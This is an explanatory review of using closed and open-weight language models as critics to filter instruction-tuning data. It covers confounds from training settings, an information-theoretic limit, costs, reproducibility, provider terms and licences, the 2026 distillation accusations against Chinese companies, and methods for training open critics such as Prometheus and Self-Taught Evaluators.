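All of these experiments judge a dataset by the student it produces, but the student also depends on how the developer trains it. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, showed how much these training choices can matter. They compared the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses with LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had chosen or written. They used 16 combinations of training settings, with two values each for the learning rate (the size of each update), the schedule for changing it, the number of examples per update, and the number of passes through the data.

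With some combinations, GPT-4o as judge preferred the student trained on long responses on all three test sets, and with others it preferred the LIMA student on all three. A researcher who tried only one combination could have honestly reported that either student was better.

The training settings often mattered more than the data. When two students were trained on LIMA with different settings, one beat the other by 142 wins to 31 on 180 test instructions. The best combinations of settings used 15 passes through the data, while most of the studies that Moon and colleagues surveyed had used three for datasets of this size. At the best settings they found, training on the longest responses still beat training on LIMA, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues.

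Moon and colleagues' result is relevant to AlpaGasus, although they did not test it. Chen and colleagues trained the smaller student for three passes in batches of 128, which is about 216 updates on the filtered data and about 1,219 on the full data. The difference they found between the two may therefore be partly due to the length of training. Their comparison understates the filter's benefit if 216 updates were too few, and overstates it if 1,219 were too many. Comparing the filtered data with the random sample avoids this problem because the student trained on the random sample also got about 216 updates, although other settings might still have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

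### Why can a filter add anything?

It may seem odd that removing examples could teach a student more. The filter writes nothing new, and every example it keeps was already in the dataset. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that says processing data cannot create information about where the data came from. If a student learns from a dataset and nothing else, it cannot end up with more information about the task than the dataset held. A critic's verdicts are a second source, and with them the limit becomes

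$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

Here $X$ is what the developer wants the student to learn, such as which answers are correct, $D$ is the dataset, $S$ is the critic's verdicts and $Z$ is the trained student. $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The last term is the information about $X$ that the verdicts add beyond what is already in the data.

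If a teacher answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, with nothing in the text to show which ones, dropping half the answers at random leaves a dataset that is still about 70 percent correct. A critic that keeps 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones leaves 630 right and 90 wrong, so the dataset is 87.5 percent correct. The uncertainty about whether a given answer is right is 0.88 bits before the critic's verdict, and the verdict removes 0.26 bits of it on average. A critic that kept every answer with the same probability would remove no uncertainty, however many answers it discarded.

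The argument doesn't require a closed critic. The outside signals that Li, Sun and Deng accept include frozen judges, written rubrics and programs that run tests, so an open-weight critic qualifies if its verdicts reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. They do require that the signal not drift along with the model being trained. They repeatedly trained one judge on its own earlier verdicts, with no external standard, and it grew harsher each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it was judging had not changed.

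*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports something close to improvement without any outside signal, which would seem to contradict the findings above. A model trained on samples it had generated gained 5.2 points with no filter, and two filters built into the method added 2.7 and 2.3 more. Most of the gain depended on using a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher and showing it a generated answer and rationale that the student didn't see. Without this setup, the full gain of 10.2 points fell to 3.1.

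This is consistent with the theorem, because a model's test score can rise without the model gaining new information. A model can contain knowledge that it doesn't use in its ordinary answers, and training may bring that knowledge out. But this does limit what a developer can conclude from the theorem. An outside critic is one way to get a better student, though it may be the only safe way over many rounds of self-training.

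The same paper also tested how much bad data harms ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the experimenters turned off both filters and made 75 percent of the answers wrong, a student trained to imitate the answers finished 4.4 points below the model it started from. A filter is clearly worth having at that level of error, but the case is weaker at lower levels. *SPARQ* (2025), which generated reasoning problems, found fine-tuning fairly tolerant of invalid examples. Its own filter, which scored problems by how often a model solved them, helped very slightly on a small dataset and hurt on a larger one.

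### Evidence from newer models

Alpaca is now a poor dataset for testing filters. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 22.9 to 10.8 percent. When the full dataset does that much harm, training on almost any smaller part of it may look like an improvement.

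Random samples are therefore an even more important comparison than they were in 2023. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports results for two students and three datasets, averaged over five random seeds. One student did better with 10,000 random examples than with the full dataset in all three cases, by up to 2.7 points, while the other did better with the full dataset each time. Someone who filtered the data for the first student and compared the result only with the full dataset could have credited the critic with a gain that came from using less data. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection from pools of millions of examples and found that many published methods did worse than random selection.

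Two studies from 2026 measure what a current closed critic adds. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to carry out tasks on websites. Google's Gemini 3 Pro invented 3,000 tasks, attempted them, and judged its own attempts, passing 2,322. On WebArena, a benchmark that checks results automatically, the student completed 31.0 percent of tasks before training, 37.0 percent when trained without the judge's filtering, and 41.5 percent with it. Filtering therefore accounts for over two fifths of the total gain. The evaluation used 381 tasks, so the difference filtering made comes to about 17 tasks.

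The same model acted and judged, but the judge had hints that the agent did not. While inventing a task, Gemini explored the website and recorded what success should look like, for instance that a repository should contain a file with a certain name. The judge could check an attempt against these facts from the site, so the setup seems different from the closed loop that Li, Sun and Deng warn about. Giving an open model the same hints would show how much of the 4.5 points remains.

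*FrontierSmith* (He, Mang et al., 2026) filters programming problems rather than responses. It turns contest problems with known solutions into open-ended ones, where programs can earn more or less credit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrites each problem and checks that the new version has no known best answer, allows several strategies and can be scored. A second filter favours problems that different attempts approach in different ways, based first on GPT-5.4's comparison of the solutions and later on their scores when run. Qwen3.5-9B then trains on 200 of the problems by reinforcement learning.

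| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | FrontierCS (0–100) | ALE-bench (rating) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 327.2 |
| 200 unfiltered problems | 8.57 | 564.4 |
| 200 filtered problems | 10.62 | 633.6 |

Filtering helped on both benchmarks when the number of problems was held equal, but the unfiltered problems produced 77 percent of the improvement on each. The experiment removed both filters at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit of filtering came from GPT-5.4's verdicts and how much from running the code. The ALE-bench score is based on only ten tasks.

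He and colleagues measured the critic's errors on cases with known answers, which more studies of filtering should do. They gave GPT-5.4's first check 100 ordinary contest problems, all of which it should have rejected, and it let 9 through. It also rejected 19 of 100 open-ended problems written by people, which it should have accepted. At these rates, the share of bad problems that rem+ain after the check depends on how many candidates are bad to begin with. If half are bad, a tenth of what passes will be bad. If four fifths are bad, the share rises to about 31 percent. The true error rate may be higher, since an unaltered contest problem is probably easier to recognize than a rewrite that almost worked.

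These gains may not carry over to easier data or stronger teachers. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a verifier checked whether a teacher had completed command-line tasks. Removing the failed attempts barely changed the student's score on one set of tasks, from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, the score rose from 53.2 to 55.4 with half the data. The scores varied by two or three points, so even the larger gain is uncertain. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues varied the teacher and used open Qwen models as critics in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026). With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the best filtering raised the student's overlap with reference answers by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. With teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gain was 0.003, which they concede may be noise. Switching from the smallest to the largest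 teacher without a filter raised the overlap by about 0.05.

A developer with a fixed budget for closed-model calls may do better to have the model revise responses than filter them. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticize and rewrite the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses, and the student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 3.2 to 6.0 percent. Mehri and colleagues saw a similar effect with newer models. Their student scored 39.0 percent when GPT-4o mini wrote the training responses in one pass, and 42.9 percent when it also commented on and revised each response. Revision keeps examples that a filter would discard, but it also means the closed model writes part of what the student imitates. A developer who wants to replace the closed model therefore needs an open teacher as well as an open critic.

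## What does the dependence cost, and do the providers' terms allow it?

Tülu 3 gives a rough idea of what a closed critic costs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Tülu 3's developers, Lambert and colleagues, spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o rate the responses to 271,000 instructions, or 3.7 cents per instruction. GPT-4o scored four responses to each instruction from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, which comes to more than 4 million scores at less than a quarter of a cent each.

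This sum is small for a company but could matter to a university group, especially one that wants to compare several grading prompts on the full dataset and has to pay for each run. Geng and colleagues avoid the expense by using no critic and always choosing a small model's response over an even smaller model's.

### What a similar job costs in 2026

Providers charge by the token, so the cost of a verdict depends on how many tokens the critic reads and writes. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and customers usually pay for that reasoning too, so actual bills are a better guide than price lists. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) reports bills for models that graded responses against one criterion at a time. In its pilot, 211 requests cost $2.01 with Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the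 experimenters paid for by the request. The full runs cost $62.30 and $4.27, a similar ratio.

Suppose a developer wants one verdict on each of four responses to 271,000 instructions, or 1,084,000 verdicts in total. GPT-4o rated the same number of responses for Tülu 3. The first two rows below scale the pilot's bills up to that total, assuming one request per response, the same average request length and no bulk discount.

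| Route | Cost per verdict | Cost of 1,084,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.95 cents | about $10,300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, through a paid service | 0.06 cents | about $700 |
| Open-weight critic on a rented GPU | 0.04 cents, plus staff time | about $450, plus $4,000 for staff |

Asking about four qualities in separate requests would roughly quadruple the first two figures. DeepSeek's figure may also be unusually low because it reflects a discount. Its full run would have cost $11.05 at list prices, and at those prices the job would cost about $2,000.

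The third row is a calculation from assumed figures, not a bill. The cost of running a critic on a rented GPU is

$$C = \frac{N\,t}{3600\,v}\,r + h\,w$$

- $N$ is the number of verdicts, 1,084,000.
- $t$ is the number of tokens per verdict, assumed to be 1,500 for the grading prompt, the instruction, the response and a short written verdict.
- $v$ is the number of tokens that the GPU handles per second, assumed to be 3,000.
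- $r$ is the rent, assumed to be $3 an hour.
- $h$ and $w$ are the extra staff hours and their hourly cost, assumed to be 40 hours at $100.

The GPU would run for about 150 hours, a little over six days. Even if it were five times slower, the rent would be only about $2,300. Staff time makes up nine tenths of the total cost because someone has to choose a critic, install the software, check a sample of its verdicts and restart the job when it crashes.

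On these assumptions, the rented GPU is cheaper than Gemini on the first job, and by much more on the second, when most of the setup is done. It saves only about $250 per job compared with DeepSeek's service, so the developer would need about 16 jobs to recover the setup cost. Someone who only wants a cheaper critic should therefore probably pay a company to run an open-weight model. The reasons to run it privately are control over the version and the data.

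The case for paid services is even stronger for small jobs. Rating Alpaca's 52,002 examples once would cost about $490 with Gemini and $34 with DeepSeek, far less than a week of an engineer's time. Buying hardware makes sense only for a developer who will keep it busy. A $30,000 GPU used around the clock for three years costs $1.14 an hour before electricity, but $200 an hour if it runs only this one job.

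Closed services are also convenient. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, lower cost per request and speed in large batches, after a trial in which open and closed critics had led to similar students. Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 12.1 seconds per request in the September study, so a million verdicts would take about five months if requested one after another, or a day and a half if requested a hundred at a time. A large provider can handle that many simultaneous requests, while a developer with one GPU has to wait or rent more. Choosing GPT-4o was reasonable in 2024, when the strongest open-weight critics needed several GPUs each. The open model is now cheaper, at least between these two models.

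### Can anyone repeat the filtering later?

A developer who reruns a closed critic next year may get different verdicts. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, discuss several reasons. Providers sometimes update their products without announcing it. One name can also cover several models. For example, OpenAI released three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the default version can change with each release. Lambert and colleagues recorded that they used the August 2024 version.

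The best-documented case of such drift is from 2023, when the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test that asked whether numbers were prime changed by up to 60 percent between their March and June versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out at the time that every number in the test was prime, so a model could gain or lose most of its score just by changing its default answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models became worse at mathematics, but it is still a serious problem for filtering, because a critic that changed in this way could go from keeping nearly all the data to dropping nearly all of it within a few months.

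A customer may get no warning before an update changes a critic's scores. In the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement* for business customers, OpenAI promises notice only of updates that materially reduce what the service can do. An update that makes a critic score half a point lower may not meet that condition, but it could make a filter with a fixed threshold discard a large part of a dataset.

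Providers also retire old models. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run either version of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 comparison. Retirement does less harm to existing datasets. The ratings behind Tülu 3's preference pairs, for example, remain a valid record of how GPT-4o scored responses in 2024. But once that version of GPT-4o is gone, nobody can add new responses scored on the same scale.

Even when a closed model's version is fixed, the provider may add hidden instructions, block some requests, edit responses or run extra reasoning that the customer never sees. If a critic gives a medical answer a low score, the developer can't tell whether the model judged the answer poor or an added safety instruction made the model cautious. Michaelov and colleagues also note that no major provider offers fully deterministic output, and that closed models often withhold the probabilities behind their answers.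 Those probabilities help a developer distinguish a confident score of 4 from one that was nearly a 5.

A developer who downloads an open-weight critic can keep that version indefinitely and run it without hidden instructions or filters. But its verdicts can change with the hardware, the software version or the numerical precision of the weights, which many developers reduce to save memory. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend reporting those details, publishing the code and storing a copy of the weights in case the original disappears. A developer who pays a host to run the critic has to trust the host to keep the version and precision fixed.

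How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for proposing solutions that people can verify independently. Filtering a dataset once is similar if the developer publishes the kept examples and tests the student, because other people can train on the same data without calling the critic. But others can check a claim that GPT-4o filters better than Qwen3 only while both versions remain available.

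### Privacy

Instruction data often include real conversations, which can contain names, medical details or company secrets. Sending them to a closed critic gives another company a copy. OpenAI promises business customers that it won't train on their content without consent and will normally delete that content within 30 days of the contract's end. Intermediaries may be less careful. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes resellers that save and sell customers' exchanges with closed models. Developers can avoid both risks by running an open critic on their own machines, but not by using one hosted by another company.

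### Is a verdict covered by the ban on competing models?

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract forbids customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November 2026, still refer to the same agreement, and a Reuters review published that month describes the restriction similarly.

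The contract defines output as what the service returns in response to the customer's input, so a score of 4.5 or the single word "keep" is output. A developer who uses these verdicts to choose training examples is using output to develop a model, just like one who trains on GPT's written answers. The contract doesn't exempt short outputs or outputs that the student model isn't trained on. The clause applies regardless of how much of the closed model's ability is transferred, although a verdict may well transfer less than a full answer.

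The more promising argument is that a small research model that its developers give away might not "compete" with ChatGPT, as a commercial chatbot obviously does. But the contract doesn't define "compete", and companies could use the free model instead of paying OpenAI, so a developer who relies on this argument risks breaching OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI makes one exception, which lets customers use its output to train models whose main purpose is to classify or organize data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. A developer can therefore train a private critic on GPT's verdicts, but the exception wouldn't cover publishing it. It is unclear whether the developer may use the critic to filter data for a competing chatbot, since GPT's verdicts would indirectly influence the chatbot.

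The other large providers have similar rules. Google forbids customers from using its Gemini services to develop competing models. This clause covers use of the service, so it applies whether Gemini writes text or only returns a score. Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters review. For consumer accounts, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also ban extracting output automatically, which almost any filtering script does.

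Under the business contract, customers own their output, but ownership doesn't release them from a promise not to use it in a certain way. If a customer breaks that promise, OpenAI can suspend the account. It could also seek compensation for lost profits, because the contract's usual limit on such claims doesn't cover a breach of these restrictions.

The clause may not apply to a developer who downloads someone else's dataset. It binds OpenAI's customers, and under the contract, responses generated for other users are not a customer's own output. When Hugging Face reused Tülu 3's preference pairs for SmolLM3, it used verdicts that OpenAI had given to Ai2. On a natural reading, this reuse falls outside any promise Hugging Face itself made to OpenAI, though a court could disagree. That reading doesn't settle whether Ai2 was allowed to use the verdicts.

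### Licences of open-weight critics

Developers who download a critic's weights have to follow the licence that comes with them. Some licences also set conditions on what people do with the model's output.

| Model | Licence | Condition on training other models with its output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own licence | A distributed model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
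| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None, and DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | None |

Until Llama 3.1, Meta banned the use of Llama's output to improve other language models. It now allows this, with the condition in the table. The condition covers all "outputs or results" of the model, so it probably applies to a model trained on data that a Llama critic filtered, even if Llama wrote none of the text. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that permit commercial use and modification.

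The last row is the most striking because gpt-oss comes from OpenAI. A developer who uses GPT-5 for verdicts is using OpenAI's service and is bound by the clause on competing models. Running a downloaded copy of gpt-oss doesn't involve the service, so developers can train a rival to ChatGPT on its verdicts.

When Ai2 assembled Olmo 3's data, Ettinger and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples with non-commercial or unclear licences and had Qwen3 recreate two datasets that other groups had made with Llama. They were less cautious with closed models, keeping responses and verdicts from GPT-4.1, but the terms differ. Meta's condition would plainly have applied to a released model, whereas OpenAI's applies only if Olmo 3 competes with OpenAI.

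Labelling a dataset of GPT-4 responses as Apache 2.0 does not release the person who generated them from their agreement with OpenAI, because licensors can only grant rights they hold. Developers who screen data therefore need to check who generated each part of it, as well as the dataset's licence.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it reported that the companies used resellers to get around this. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees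 had evaded its restrictions too.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts at 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges from May through July and accused several other companies. Most of the alleged campaigns aimed to collect Claude's written reasoning, but some also used Claude as a critic.

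| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged use as a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | None described |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | None described |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Earlier, graded responses for reinforcement learning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Judged outputs; scored and filtered training data |
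| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Judged the quality of some answers |

Anthropic also describes a campaign in which Zhipu took solutions to computer security problems from another American company's model and had Claude grade them. Both the teacher and the critic were closed models, as in many of the open pipelines described earlier. Anthropic presents such grading as part of illicit distillation, so it evidently thinks even short verdicts can be harmful.

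Size alone doesn't separate these campaigns from ordinary research. Anthropic first attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than the 271,000 instructions whose responses GPT-4o rated for Tülu 3. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique, and defines the illicit kind as covert, unauthorized and on an industrial scale. Ai2, which built Tülu 3, named GPT-4o as its critic in a public paper, while the Chinese companies are accused of hiding their identities.

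Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to specific companies based on internet addresses, account metadata and information from partners, and it has published descriptions of this material but not the underlying logs. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports US restrictions on selling chips to China. The accusations may still be true, and OpenAI and the US government have made similar ones.

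The government's main statement is a September 2026 advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some details are questionable. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both went on sale after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI's licence allows anyone to distil it.

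The US government has also used threats and diplomacy. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July of financial sanctions and export blacklisting. That month, according to AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against actual theft, but they made no firm commitment.

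The public replies come mostly from officials and unnamed insiders, not from the accused companies. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed the American view that distillation is the main reason the gap between the countries' models has narrowed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment in November. ByteDance, a large Chinese company, seems to have avoided distillation. Stan reports that its founder banned researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result.

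For its November review, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Much of what it found was public research. In 2024, for example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Ai2 did much the same with GPT-4.1 for Olmo 3. The Shanghai team warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

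Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, developers who replace a closed critic with one of these models would still be relying indirectly on a closed model. This accusation does not affect Olmo 3, which used the older Qwen3.

### Contract, fraud and copyright

Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, which even an honest, paying customer can commit by training a competing model on the output.

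Fraud concerns how someone obtained access. Anthropic alleges the use of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys, which would be wrong even if nobody trained a model on the results. A developer who opens an account in its own name and pays the bill isn't committing this kind of fraud, whatever the terms say about competing models.

A copyright claim would be harder to win. Ridoan Karim of Monash University argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* (2026) that a model's output has no human author, and that courts and most copyright offices require one. An American appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Karim also argues that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and that copyright protects the expression of ideas but not methods or systems. This second argument is even stronger for verdicts, because a score from 1 to 5 contains almost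 no expression to protect. OpenAI has weakened any claim of its own by assigning whatever rights it has in the output to its business customers. Other claims remain possible, such as one for theft of trade secrets, or one by someone whose copyrighted text the model reproduced.

For an open developer in a country where these services are sold, the contract is therefore the main legal risk. Efforts to stop distillation may also cause practical problems. Anthropic looks for many repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, especially from coordinated accounts. A filtering job also sends the same grading prompt thousands of times, though normally from one account. The American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, and Anthropic is working on ways to make Claude's output less useful for illicit training without harming legitimate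 customers. If a provider mistook an honest filtering job for an attack and altered the scores, the developer might train on badly filtered data without noticing. Occasionally sending the critic examples with known answers would catch large changes but could easily miss subtle ones.

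## How is an open model trained to be a critic?

Instead of using a closed critic, a developer can prompt an open-weight model to do the grading. This worked badly in 2023. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023) reported that it was extremely hard to get Llama-2-Chat, a Meta chat model, to give its score in a machine-readable form. Open models now follow such instructions much better, and Ai2 used Qwen3 32B off the shelf as a critic for Olmo 3. Developers who train a critic hope to get better verdicts than prompting gives, or equally good ones from a smaller model.

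To train a critic, developers need responses whose correct verdicts they already know. Some have taken the verdicts from a closed model, some have taken them from people, and others build pairs of responses in which one is worse by design.

### Copying a closed model

GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the training data for Prometheus. Kim and colleagues wrote only the first 50 rubrics. Each rubric names a quality to grade, such as formality, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then did the following:

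1. It read four rubrics at a time and wrote new ones, until there were 1,000.
2. It wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, with a reference answer that would deserve a 5.
3. For each instruction it wrote five responses, one to deserve each score, and feedback explaining the score.

This produced 100,000 examples, with 20,000 at each score. For each example, GPT-4 started with a score and wrote a response to fit it, instead of grading an existing response. This guarantees an even spread of scores, which real responses rarely have. But the labels are right only if GPT-4 can write a response that deserves exactly a 2 when asked for one. A model's deliberate mistakes may also differ from the accidental ones a filter has to catch.

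Kim and colleagues also told GPT-4 how many sentences to write, so that good and bad responses would be about equally long. Otherwise the critic could have learned to reward length.

They trained Llama-2-Chat, in its 7- and 13-billion-parameter sizes, by supervised fine-tuning with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ contains the instruction, the response, the rubric and the reference answer, and $y$ is the feedback followed by the score. As usual in supervised fine-tuning, the loss covers only $y$. When Kim and colleagues included the instruction in the loss, the critic became worse. The feedback comes before the score, so it can influence the score, unlike the explanations that ChatGPT wrote for AlpaGasus.

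The reference answer makes grading easier because the critic can compare the response with a good one instead of solving the problem itself. But relying on it is a drawback for filtering, because a developer who already had a top-scoring answer to every instruction could train the student on those answers.

Prometheus can score a response but has no training in choosing between two. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added that training without generating any new responses. The existing data had five responses to each of 20,000 instructions, which made ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 pairs in total. The existing scores showed which response in each pair was better, and GPT-4 wrote a comparison of the two.

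Kim and colleagues then trained two copies of the same model, one to score responses and one to compare them, and merged their weights. In the simplest version,

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{compare}}$$

If a weight is 0.2 in one copy and 0.4 in the other, an equal mix makes it 0.3. The released critics use a variant that first randomly discards some of the changes from fine-tuning and scales up the rest. Kim and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, two open-weight models from the French company Mistral.

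Merging worked better than training one model on both tasks. With Mistral-7B, the merged critic's scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4's, against 0.49 for the jointly trained critic. Merging two copies that had both learned to score gave only 0.52, so the benefit seems to come from combining the tasks. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully explain the benefit.

Several other critics from 2023 were also trained on closed models' judgments. PandaLM was trained to compare responses using verdicts from GPT-3.5, and JudgeLM using verdicts from GPT-4. JudgeLM's developers also swapped the order of the responses during training to make the critic less sensitive to order. Auto-J, with 13 billion parameters, learned both scoring and comparison from GPT-4 in a single round of training. This joint approach did worse than merging in the later experiments.

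A developer who trains an open critic to copy GPT-4's judgments needs GPT-4 only for the training. Prometheus 2 learned from 300,000 pieces of GPT-4's feedback, whereas GPT-4o rated more than a million responses for Tülu 3 alone. Once trained, an open critic can filter any number of datasets, and it will still work after OpenAI retires GPT-4.

However, the critic keeps the preferences GPT-4 had when it produced the training data, including any bad ones. A developer needs new training data to correct those preferences or add a grading format. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus 2 can only give scores from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses, so someone who wants a checklist or a ten-point scale may have to go back to a closed model. The providers' terms on competing models also matter, since the critic trains directly on a closed model's text.

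### Learning from people

In 2023, Meta researchers presented Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained partly on criticism that users posted on Stack Exchange and Reddit and on critiques by paid annotators. Shepherd writes comments instead of scores, so it is better suited to revising responses than to filtering them.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain ratings, which are easier to use for a filter. The second version, HelpSteer2, has about 10,000 examples, with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, combined the five ratings with recommended weights:

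$$s = 0.65\,\text{help} + 0.8\,\text{corr} + 0.45\,\text{coh} + 0.55\,\text{comp} - 0.4\,\text{verb}$$

If two responses differ only by two points of verbosity, the more verbose one scores 0.8 lower. Someone who wanted long, detailed answers could change the verbosity weight without collecting new annotations. The Prometheus data can't be reweighted this way because each response is scored on only one rubric.

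Ratings don't include the reasoning behind a verdict, so Wang and colleagues gave the ratings to a language model and had it write the reasoning. They kept the judgments that agreed with the weighted score and used them to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA has used the same ratings to train a reward model, which doesn't require written reasoning.

Human judgments are the most direct evidence of what people want, but they are expensive, especially for programming and mathematics, which require expert annotators. Wang and colleagues also point out that these judgments go out of date. The annotators rated responses from older models, but the critic has to grade responses from newer, better models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot.

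### Making a response that should lose

Wang and colleagues' main method needs no ratings from people or closed models. Suppose the instruction is to explain why ice floats. A language model answers it, then writes a similar instruction, such as explaining why ice melts, and answers that too. The second answer may be fluent and correct, but it doesn't explain why ice floats, so it should rank below the first.

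Wang and colleagues took 20,582 instructions that call for reasoning from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used only the users' messages and had Mixtral-8x22B, a larger open-weight model from Mistral, write both responses.

1. The current critic judges each pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning before its verdict.
2. The developers keep one judgment, drawn at random from those that picked the right response. If all 15 picked the wrong one, they drop the pair.
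3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct trains on the judgments they kept, by supervised fine-tuning, and becomes the next critic.

They repeated this for five rounds, starting from the original Llama each time. Mixtral supplied the judgments for the first round, and the Llama critic supplied them after that.

Here the critic writes the reasoning, but the way the pair was made determines the correct verdict, which stays the same between rounds. In the similar self-training that went wrong for Li, Sun and Deng, the judge learned from its own verdicts, right or wrong.

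The synthetic pairs were at least as useful as human ratings. After four rounds of training, the critic scored 87.7 percent on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better one is known. A critic trained the same way on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 scored 87.0 percent.

But the losing responses all fail in a similar way, so a critic can learn to spot an answer to the wrong question without learning to find one wrong step in a long calculation. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad response, and the resulting critic scored lower (80.7 against 83.8 in that comparison). The method also needs a starting model that already judges reasonably well, and they tried it only at 70 billion parameters.

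The company Atla trained Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter critic, on a different contrast, between right and wrong verdicts on the same responses. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, with scores, yes-or-no labels and choices between two responses. For each example, the developers paired the known verdict with a made-up opposing one. If the right score was 2, for instance, the wrong one was 4 or 5. A language model then wrote a critique arguing for each verdict.

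Each example thus became a preference pair, with both sides being judgments of the same response or responses. The developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these pairs with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

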